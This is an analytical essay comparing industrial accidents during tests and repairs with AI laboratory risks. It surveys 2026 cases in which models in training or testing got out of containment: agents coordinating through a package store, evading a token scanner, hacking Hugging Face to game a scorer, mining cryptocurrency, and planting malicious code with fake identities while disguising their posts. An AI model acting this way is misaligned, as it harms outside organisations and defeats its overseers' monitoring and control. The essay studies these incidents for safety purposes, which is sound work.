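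At least 66 people died. Only six of the patients whose locations the researchers mapped lived or worked in Compound 19, although nobody interviewed its residents. The escaped spores could have weighed a few milligrams or nearly a gram, depending on how many it takes to kill someone. On the lower estimate, people in a pipe workshop 2.8 km downwind breathed in about nine spores each, and about 2% of them died.

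The usual explanation for the release is a maintenance error. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone removed a clogged exhaust filter without replacing it, and the machines then ran as usual for several hours. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the release to a miscommunication about a filter removed for cleaning. But the trade publication Infection Control Today describes the filter as faulty, which would suggest an equipment failure. Meselson and colleagues established the place and day of the release but wrote that its cause "remains to be learned".

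Sverdlovsk is therefore strong evidence of how far harm can reach, but weaker evidence about which phase of work caused it. If the story of the missing filter is true, a hazard created during maintenance spread during production. The death toll is also uncertain because the KGB confiscated the hospital records. Witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths, and one article put the number as high as a thousand.

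### Chernobyl, 1986

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine could keep powering the cooling pumps while it slowed to a stop. A power surge destroyed the reactor. Soviet experts blamed the operators almost entirely, and the International Atomic Energy Agency at first found their explanation plausible. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design.

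The most obvious missing protection was the emergency cooling system. Operators had isolated it the previous afternoon, as an approved step in the test, and then run the reactor at half power for about 11 hours without it. The IAEA considered this a sign of poor safety culture but believed it had no effect on the accident.

The loss of a working shutdown system mattered much more, and it came about in several steps:

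1. The plan called for a test at 700 megawatts of heat, but power fell to 30 and the operators could raise it only to 200. They changed the procedure on the spot and went ahead.
2. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. To keep the reaction going, the operators withdrew almost all the control rods.
3. In this state, extra steam in the core increased the power. When the pumps slowed, less water flowed through the core and more of it boiled.
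4. An emergency shutdown sent the rods back in. Each had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons, and as the rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. This briefly raised the power there, and full insertion took 18 seconds.

The shutdown itself was therefore probably a decisive cause of the disaster. Engineers had discovered the effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, and the chief designer had promised changes that were never made. The operators also could not easily see how much control they had left, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

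About 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months, and the authorities evacuated some 116,000 people that year. Radioactive material spread over much of Europe. Thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer, though few of them died of it. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Estimates that include small doses across Europe are much higher, but they depend on disputed assumptions about the risk from such doses.

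The trigger is uncertain too. The IAEA thought the falling water flow had contributed to the surge. In objections published in Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, put the fall at 10% over 36 seconds. Dyatlov had supervised the test and had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but the IAEA also accepts that nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

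### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for more than three hours without letting any out, because an operator had closed the valve that should have sent it to storage. In its final report, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that the liquid was 48 metres deep at 1.04 p.m., while the control system showed a depth of 2.4 metres and falling. A separate alarm for high levels did not go off.

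The tower overflowed into a pipe, and the pressure opened three relief valves. For six minutes they discharged liquid into a drum with an open stack. The design dated from the 1950s, and neither BP nor the previous owner had connected the drum to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

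The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. It damaged houses up to three quarters of a mile (1.2 km) away, and the authorities told 43,000 people to stay indoors. But all the dead were contractors who were not involved in the start-up. They were in or near temporary trailers inside the refinery, some as close as 37 metres to the drum. According to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, BP had put the trailers there for convenient access to work sites. An industry standard now bans lightweight wooden trailers from such areas.

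BP's own investigators blamed the explosion on personnel failures before and during the start-up, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *BP blames personnel mistakes for refinery explosion* (2005). The CSB blamed failings at every level of the company, including budget cuts and reduced training and staffing. The operators did depart from the start-up procedure, but the CSB better explains why nobody noticed for three hours. Instruments gave wrong readings, the control screen did not clearly show the imbalance between flows in and out, and BP had not assigned the extra operator its own staffing assessment recommended.

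### Counts and the exposure behind them

Three disasters prove that such accidents are possible, but they are not enough to estimate how often tests and start-ups harm people outside the site. The most quoted figures come from the chemical industry. A CSB safety digest states that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. Its footnote cites a 1995 industry guide, which cites a 1992 list of large property losses. The figure may therefore describe only expensive accidents, and it does not measure harm to neighbours specifically.

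The digest also attributes half of refinery incidents to start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. This comes from Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a 2010 article by two ExxonMobil engineers. They add a figure for exposure, writing that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in such "transient" operations. If transient operations take up 10% of the time and produce 50% of the incidents, their rate compared with normal operation is:

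$$\frac{0.5/0.1}{0.5/0.9} = 9$$

However, the engineers' definition of transient operations includes runaway reactions, responses to critical alarms and escapes of material, so a plant in the middle of an accident counts as being in a transient operation. If Duguid's 1998 analysis, the source of the 50%, used a similar definition, the definition itself accounts for part of the high rate. The 10% is also a general estimate rather than a measurement. In Chemical Processing's *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations*, a specialist knew of nobody who keeps general statistics on start-ups or shutdowns.

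The CSB's own cases suggest a smaller share. In a bulletin issued six months after Texas City, the CSB (2005) counted three start-ups of continuous equipment among the 38 significant incidents it had investigated since 1998, or 8%, excluding start-ups of batch equipment. The three accidents killed 22 people, presumably including the 15 killed at Texas City. The bulletin does not give the total number of start-ups, and the CSB's investigations are not a random sample.

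Nuclear work offers a more direct comparison between experiments and production. A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000) lists 60 of them:

| Setting | Accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that process nuclear material | 22 | 9 |
| Experiments and research reactors | 38 | 12 |

Experiments and research reactors account for 63% of the accidents and 57% of the deaths. These shares cannot be converted into rates without the number of experiments and the hours of plant operation. They also do not exactly separate non-routine from routine work, since people in processing plants sometimes improvised too. At Tokaimura in Japan in 1999, workers used buckets to pour uranium solution into an unsuitable tank, and two of them died.

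All 21 people who died in these accidents worked at the sites. Among the accidents in processing plants, only the one at Tokaimura exposed members of the public to a measurable dose of radiation, and the dose was below the annual limit for workers. Experiments with very dangerous material can therefore go wrong dozens of times without killing anyone outside the site.

Oil and gas production has a similar record. Member companies of the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers reported 2,120 leaks in the most serious class from 2015 to 2024 (IOGP, 2025). These leaks killed 48 workers and one outsider over about 16 billion hours of work. The hours measure only workers' exposure, and many of the sites are offshore, with hardly any neighbours.

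### Thalidomide in trials and on the market

Ordinary use can do far more harm than a test. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. The manufacturer withdrew it there in late 1961, after doctors linked it to severe malformations in newborns. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The harm came from pharmacists selling the drug and patients taking it as intended, rather than from an escape or a protection failing during a repair.

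The United States did not approve thalidomide at the time, but a company gave it to about 20,000 patients there in what it described as clinical trials. American authorities identified 17 affected children, some of whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad. Most of the harm occurred in countries where the drug was on the market, because far more pregnant women took it there. The smaller number of American cases therefore does not show that the drug was safer when given in a trial.

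The case also shows that products on sale, and not only tests, can be dangerous. The manufacturer had not properly tested thalidomide in pregnancy before selling it. Suitable animal tests might have revealed the danger, although rats and mice are much less sensitive to the drug than rabbits.

### What lets harm leave the site

In each of the disasters, something on the site could travel a long way and the barrier that should have contained it was missing or useless at the time, whereas neither was true of most criticality accidents.

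| Case | What could travel | What happened to the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk | Spores light enough to drift for kilometres | Maintenance probably removed the exhaust filter |
| Chernobyl | The reactor's energy and radioactive contents | The test left the shutdown rods where inserting them raised the power |
| Texas City | Flammable liquid and the energy of its explosion | The start-up overfilled the tower, and the stack had no flare |

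Only Sverdlovsk fits the simplest version of this explanation, in which the work itself removes the barrier, and the account of the filter there is second-hand. At Chernobyl, the system that the operators had deliberately switched off probably made no difference, while the one they were relying on made things worse. The reactor's enclosure was also too weak by design, because it could withstand only about two of its many fuel channels bursting at once. At Texas City, the lack of a flare was a permanent defect, and the start-up sent more liquid to the stack than it could handle. Non-routine work can therefore endanger outsiders either by removing a barrier or by putting the system into a state that the barrier was never adequate for.

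How far the harm spreads depends mainly on what escapes. An explosion weakens with distance, and anthrax does not normally pass between people, so both disasters had a natural limit. A contagious pathogen could keep spreading after the leak had stopped, even if only a tiny amount had escaped. This is one reason *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) includes biological agents among the closest parallels to AI in its survey of rules for hazardous research.

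## Whether AI laboratories share the conditions that injure robot workers

Harm from a test or repair can spread beyond the site, but that does not make an AI laboratory similar to a robot cell. The argument from robots to AI laboratories still depends on its third premise, that laboratories share the conditions that cause robot injuries, and its fourth, that no difference between the two cases invalidates the inference.

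Seven conditions recurred in the robot accidents. Much of the evidence on whether AI laboratories share them dates from July 2026 or later, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed containment failures. A containment failure occurs when a model being trained or tested acts on systems or people outside its test environment. Models from both companies had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests.

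In this table, training means reinforcement learning, not pretraining.

| Condition in factories | Counterpart in laboratories | Training | Safety testing | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection is off | The model runs without refusals, filters or monitoring | Sometimes | Often, on purpose | Often |
| Somebody is within reach | The model can act on valuable systems | If isolation fails | If isolation fails | Yes, on purpose |
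| The system is unproven | Nobody knows what the model can or will do | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first |
| The machine's state is unclear | Tests and real action are hard to tell apart | Yes | Yes | Less often |
| Someone else can restore power | Another person or program can open access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There is pressure to resume production | There is pressure to release or use the model | Yes | Yes | Probably |
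| Familiarity breeds confidence | Uneventful runs make the work seem safe | Some evidence | Some evidence | Unknown |

### Protections that are off

Factories suspend some protection during a repair because the robot has to move, and laboratories do the same during safety tests because safeguards hide what the testers want to measure. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign by itself, the fully trained model refused. Only tests of the "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, showed that the model fell well short of the ability needed.

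The same reasoning explains the set-up of the tests in which Claude models broke into three organisations. Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the models kept their safety training but ran without the usual monitoring and without the classifiers that screen a released model's inputs and outputs. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the break-ins.

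OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a test without the safeguards of public release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this kind of test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they did not cover these tests. The current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

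The choice of model also matters. In a later test based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Protection can also be turned off by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting meant for internal use that disabled blocking and logging on Anthropic's platforms for human feedback. About 50,000 contractors had access over eleven months. This resembles a broken interlock more than a deliberate test, because nobody had decided that the work required turning the protection off.

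*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies accept weaker safeguards in internal use because they control the environment and the users are employees. But internal use does not have to be less protected than outside use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that Astra had to pass before internal use, an initial period of restricted access, and monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI then based its monitoring of outside use on the internal system.

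### Access to real systems

A robot can only hurt people within reach of its arm. A model's reach depends on its access to computers, which companies grant on purpose when they use models internally. As examples of this access, Kwon and Casper list reading the company's own code, changing experimental code, starting training runs and directing other AI systems. Anthropic considers the danger that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions.

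Isolation during training and testing is supposed to keep anything valuable out of the models' reach. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on separate equipment with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data, but an internet connection had been left open. At OpenAI, the isolated computers could use an internal store of software packages, which had internet access to download more. The models found a way to send their own requests through the store.

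This condition holds by design in internal use and by accident in the other two phases. A gap in a factory fence exposes only the people who walk through it, but a network connection left open by accident can expose any poorly protected computer on the internet. One of the Claude models scanned about 9,000 targets.

### Models and tasks that nobody has proved

Anthropic writes that a model undergoes safety testing before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". The uncertainty continues into internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that tests had missed and that appeared only when staff used a new model for long tasks. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card, Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview also missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged later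 in monitored internal use.

The tasks that a model trains on can be untested too. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from broken tasks to scoring that a model could cheat.

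Such faults can make a model more dangerous later. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its isolated computer and attack other systems to succeed at its task. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The before-and-after comparison is better evidence of cause than the robot investigations provide, because only the training changed. The result also matches the factory pattern in which a mistake during installation hurts someone years later.

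### Telling a test from real action

A worker who finds a motionless robot may not know whether it is off or waiting. In an AI laboratory, the model can make a similar mistake about its surroundings. Anthropic had instructed the Claude models that they had no internet access, so the models initially treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took the 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged.

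Clear instructions help keep an AI model within the limits of a test. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they explicitly forbade using it, the model did so in two of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so nobody knows how well these rates predict its behaviour on real systems.

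People can also misread a model because it may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, although the effect on behaviour has been modest so far.

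Robots don't have this second problem, because a robot moves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. The problem also arises mainly in testing. In OpenAI's records of real coding work inside the company, models showed signs of suspecting a test in only 0.76% of cases.

### Other people's switches, pressure and familiarity

In a factory, a colleague who restores power can endanger the person inside the cell. Laboratories have the same problem when the people who rely on isolation don't control it. Anthropic's test environment was open to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the environment. At OpenAI, one team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in July did not understand its significance, and testing resumed.

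Software can also grant access without a person deciding to. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document, describes how an AI agent following old instructions started other agents with their permission checks off. One of those agents deleted many computing jobs. At OpenAI, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

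Evidence on pressure is mixed. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complained that new models were arriving every month or two and that outside testers had only days to test them. Apollo had three days with Astra. Kwon and Casper add that a company can gain such an advantage from automating scarce expertise that it has strong reasons to use its best models internally.

But both companies have also stopped work at considerable cost. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after it saw signs of cheating, and later it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. By contrast, supervisors at Ajin let people enter robot cells without lockout. The companies' decisions do not remove competitive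 pressure, and Anthropic says pacing the whole field requires coordination between industry and government.

The evidence that AI laboratories share robot workers' overconfidence is weaker, though problems can be rare enough that staff seldom see one. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of these runs at random would have had a 96% chance of seeing no break-in. Human reviewers at Anthropic also dismissed some warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, but a wrong dismissal need not come from familiarity. A laboratory can use software to read every transcript, whereas a factory rarely has a record of every visit to a robot.

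The third premise therefore holds best for safety testing, which by design combines missing protection with unknown abilities. It also holds for internal use, mainly because of the access models have there, but pretraining has little in common with robot repair.

### METR's case against consumer-product testing

If harm can arise during development, a test before release may come too late. METR made this argument in January 2025, well before the containment failures of 2026. Car makers run crash tests, toy makers check for choking hazards and drug companies run clinical trials because the main danger is to the consumer. METR accepts that the same approach would suit AI if most of its risks came from malicious users or mass adoption. But it argues that a powerful model can also endanger the public while only its developer has it, by three routes:

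- **Theft.** Someone could steal the weights, or the research secrets needed to build a similar model. Testing the model before release does little about this.
- **Misuse by insiders.** Employees could use the model for their own purposes. A test that takes place after internal use has begun cannot prevent what they have already done.
- **Unintended goals.** A model could sabotage AI research, copy its weights out of the company or recruit human supporters by persuasion or coercion. A test just before release would not catch this during training or internal use.

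METR concedes that testing before release still prevents many harms, such as criminals using a public service for cyberattacks or knowledge about weapons of mass destruction spreading widely. Its criticism that these tests are not enough is credible, partly because METR applies it to its own past work.

The incidents of 2026 support METR's view that models can harm outsiders before release, but they do not fully match its three routes, because the tests themselves caused the harm. Anthropic found no evidence that the models in its three cases had goals of their own. It concluded that they were doing their assigned tasks, mostly in the false belief that the targets were simulated. A laboratory that tested earlier, as METR recommends, but changed nothing else could therefore have the same accident sooner.

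### Differences between a robot and a model

Several differences bear on the fourth premise, and they push in opposite directions.

A robot usually injures the person working on it, while the break-ins harmed organisations that had no part in the tests. This difference weakens the inference from robots to AI laboratories. Injuries concentrate in robot repair partly because the repairer is the only person inside the fence, and nobody outside an AI laboratory is in a comparable position. The difference also strengthens the case for protection, since outsiders have not agreed to the risk and may not notice the harm. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion.

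Models can also look for ways around an obstacle, whereas the robot that killed the die-cast operator in 1984 only kept pressing along its programmed path. OpenAI's model for long tasks spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated computer so it could post a result on a public website. Another time, when a scanner blocked it from using an access token, the model split the token in two and reassembled it later to avoid detection. Earlier models had stopped when they were blocked.

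This difference calls for stronger containment, especially in cybersecurity tests, which reward persistence and are run many thousands of times by developers. But a model can sometimes stop itself. In one of Anthropic's three cases, the model ended its attack after concluding that the target was real. An ordinary robot needs a sensor or a person to stop it, so training may eventually give models a protection that most factory machinery lacks.

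Locking out a robot makes it safe for as long as the lock stays on, but switching off a model does not, because someone can still steal the weights and run them. The developer therefore has to start protecting the weights during training. If it publishes them, it cannot recall the copies, which makes the decision to release more important.

The last two differences are strong reasons for protection at release. A public model is available to people who want to misuse it, whereas strangers do not normally operate a factory's robots. Public release also increases exposure enormously, so even a very low rate of harm can produce a large amount of harm in total.

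OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor flagged 34 cases (0.063%) of seriously unwanted behaviour, a category that includes deleting cloud data without approval. If outside users gave the model 100 million tasks and the rate stayed the same, the monitor would flag about 63,000 cases. This projection is only an illustration, because OpenAI warns that internal and external tasks differ, and a flag does not mean that anyone was harmed.

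The hundredfold effect of ChatGPT's ordinary set-up allows another rough comparison. If release safeguards cut the rate of break-ins by that factor, public use would cause more break-ins than unprotected testing once outsiders ran more than 100 times as many comparable tasks. Most users never ask a model to attack a computer, so comparable tasks are much rarer than conversations.

### Robots without fences

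A released AI model may also be closer to an unfenced robot in a shared workspace than to a robot in a classic fenced cell. The fence makes production safe by keeping people out, so injuries in non-routine work stand out. A released model works directly with users, who give it their files, code and questions. Like people working beside an unfenced robot, they may be exposed during ordinary operation.

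This objection also weakens the comparison with AI. In the invented factory, non-routine work accounted for most injuries only after the fence went up. If public use of AI resembles the factory without a fence, the records of fenced robots give little reason to expect most AI harm to occur before release.

Injury records give the objection some support. Among the 486 Ohio compensation claims in which Suresh and colleagues could tell whether the robot had a cage, 336 (69%) involved a robot without one. We don't know how many robots in Ohio were uncaged, so we cannot say that uncaged robots were more dangerous than caged ones. The claims also don't distinguish injuries during production from injuries during non-routine work. But they show that injuries around uncaged robots are common enough to matter.

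The strongest argument that AI laboratories share these conditions is that their staff encounter each new ability first, often with the fewest protections. A collaborative robot is supposed to have working limits on its speed and force when it enters a shared workspace, but someone has to test the machine before anyone can rely on those limits. Similarly, the safeguards used on a released model are often off during capability tests, even though the model may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

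Some of the most capable models never leave the laboratory. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports on an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was also a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. Safeguards applied only to the public product would not have covered either model.

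A laboratory that encounters a danger first also has a chance to remove it. When OpenAI's model for long tasks misbehaved during internal use, the company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

This reply better supports the claim that the rate of harm inside laboratories is high than the claim that laboratories account for a large share of all harm. It is also stronger for dangers a laboratory can discover, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, than for those it cannot fully discover, such as what millions of strangers will try to do with the model or how much they will come to depend on it. OpenAI concluded from its internal trial that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Internal use cannot reveal every behaviour either, because a company's engineers give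 a model a much narrower range of tasks than the public does.

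## Incidents during AI training and safety testing

Between December 2025 and October 2026, developers and testers published accounts of eight cases of an AI model in training or testing getting out of its test environment or acting beyond the limits of its test. News reports often called them escapes, a word that covers three different situations. Some models broke through a barrier, others found one that somebody had left open by mistake, and in one case the testers had deliberately connected the models to the internet. A stronger barrier would help against break-outs but not against a connection that nobody knew was open.

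### Cryptocurrency mining during training

ROME is an agent, a model that works through tasks by running code and using other software. A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba built it and described it in *Let It Flow* (2025). Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

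The team first took the firewall alerts for an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network or an intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular times across different training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code. ROME had used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a remote-access channel to an outside computer. The task instructions did not call for either action, and neither was needed to complete the tasks.

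The timestamps are good evidence that the model caused the traffic, but why it did so is less clear. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, yet it is not obvious how mining could have raised the model's score. The paper also doesn't give the incident's date or duration. The known harm was to the developer, which lost computing time. The team responded by adding training examples in which a task contains a hidden security trap and the model takes the safe path.

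### An escape that the testers requested

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The computer was meant to reach only a few online services, but the model found a way onto the wider internet. The researcher learned of this from an unexpected email.

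Up to that point the model had followed its instructions, so the test showed a weak barrier and a capable model, not disobedience. But the model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic says that since developing Mythos Preview it has used its models to look for weaknesses in its test environments.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

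OpenAI's models broke out without being asked, and OpenAI traces the first signs to training runs in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using online files without internet access. The agent tried and failed to reach the files through the company's internal store of software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and replied, and the store became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet.

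A month later, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to the test, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The run continued until heavy use crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the routes it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents regained internet access the next day.

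Between 11 and 13 July, the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other services. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days and contacted the FBI. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a model from a leading American laboratory, but that model's cybersecurity safeguards interfered, so it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The attacking models ran without the safeguards used for public release.

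Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. It realised that its models were involved on 20 July, after an alert about activity inside its own systems. By then, 12 days had passed since the agents returned to the internet and 55 since they first reached it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents had been able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI stopped the test, removed the package store from its research environment and, by 25 July, halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

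OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board in July and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas The Decoder says they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Many agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the other agents.

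This is the best evidence on motive in any of the eight cases, although the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and the company could remove non-public information from their account. Their assignment also did not cover the earlier events in training.

Those events may have contributed to the attack. The research agents that set up the new message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI's account makes it plausible that the model learned in training what it later did in the test. The break-in counts as a safety-testing incident because the harm occurred then, but part of the hazard probably came from training.

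### One faulty set-up at three companies

In the tests that the firm Irregular built, the models did not need to break out. Anthropic now counts four incidents in these tests, one more than it reported in July. Each time, an internet connection that should have been closed was open:

- In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
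- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.
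- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure, and found the last three incidents by the next day. The earliest of these dated from April. The January incident was not discovered until August because the first search had missed a set of records. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security drive in April, but admits that the drive overlooked tests, especially those in outside environments. It had generally reviewed only a sample of test records after the tests had run. After the discovery, it paused outside cybersecurity tests and now requires partners to isolate and monitor them.

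In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend, but it has since changed its view. Its investigators reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of the same evidence without the preceding history, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

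These experiments are more convincing than the July diagnosis, which relied heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. They also make the research model's decision to stop less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

The same supplier's tests caused problems at two other companies. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. The exercise may have been the same one that misled Opus 4.7. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, paused the tests and added safeguards.

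Accounts of Meta's case differ in tone. The US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote in a letter to the company that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had conducted "an autonomous attack" and questioned Meta's containment. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model changed the victim's internal systems. But Irregular told Reuters, in a story carried by The News, that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed and involved no escape. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration. Both descriptions can be true, because a model can attack a real company without escaping containment.

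Six incidents at three companies therefore came from one supplier's tests. They count as several cases for studying how models behave when they find an open connection, but as little more than one for estimating how often laboratories leave connections open. Similarly, if an integrator sold the same faulty interlock to three factories, that would count as one design error.

### Deliberate internet access at UK AISI

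The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks, with the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

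In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases.

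The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, a general security alarm flagged data leaving through a network that hides the origin of traffic, and staff stopped all runs within an hour. Nobody had been monitoring the test itself as it ran. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI's cybersecurity tests no longer include open internet access as standard. The institute now requires a specific justification for it and is introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

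Some prompts wrongly gave the agents reason to believe that no permitted solution existed, and the agents had received no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet. These faults don't entirely excuse the model, because it also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Simulations may not predict what a model does on the real internet, but in this case they match what Mythos 5 had already done there.

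### Moonshot's Kimi K3

The mildest case involved Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The security firm Frontier Security was testing how well the model could defend computers. According to The Next Web (2026), it found an open internet connection, downloaded the answers from the public site GitHub and read them, but did not attack anyone.

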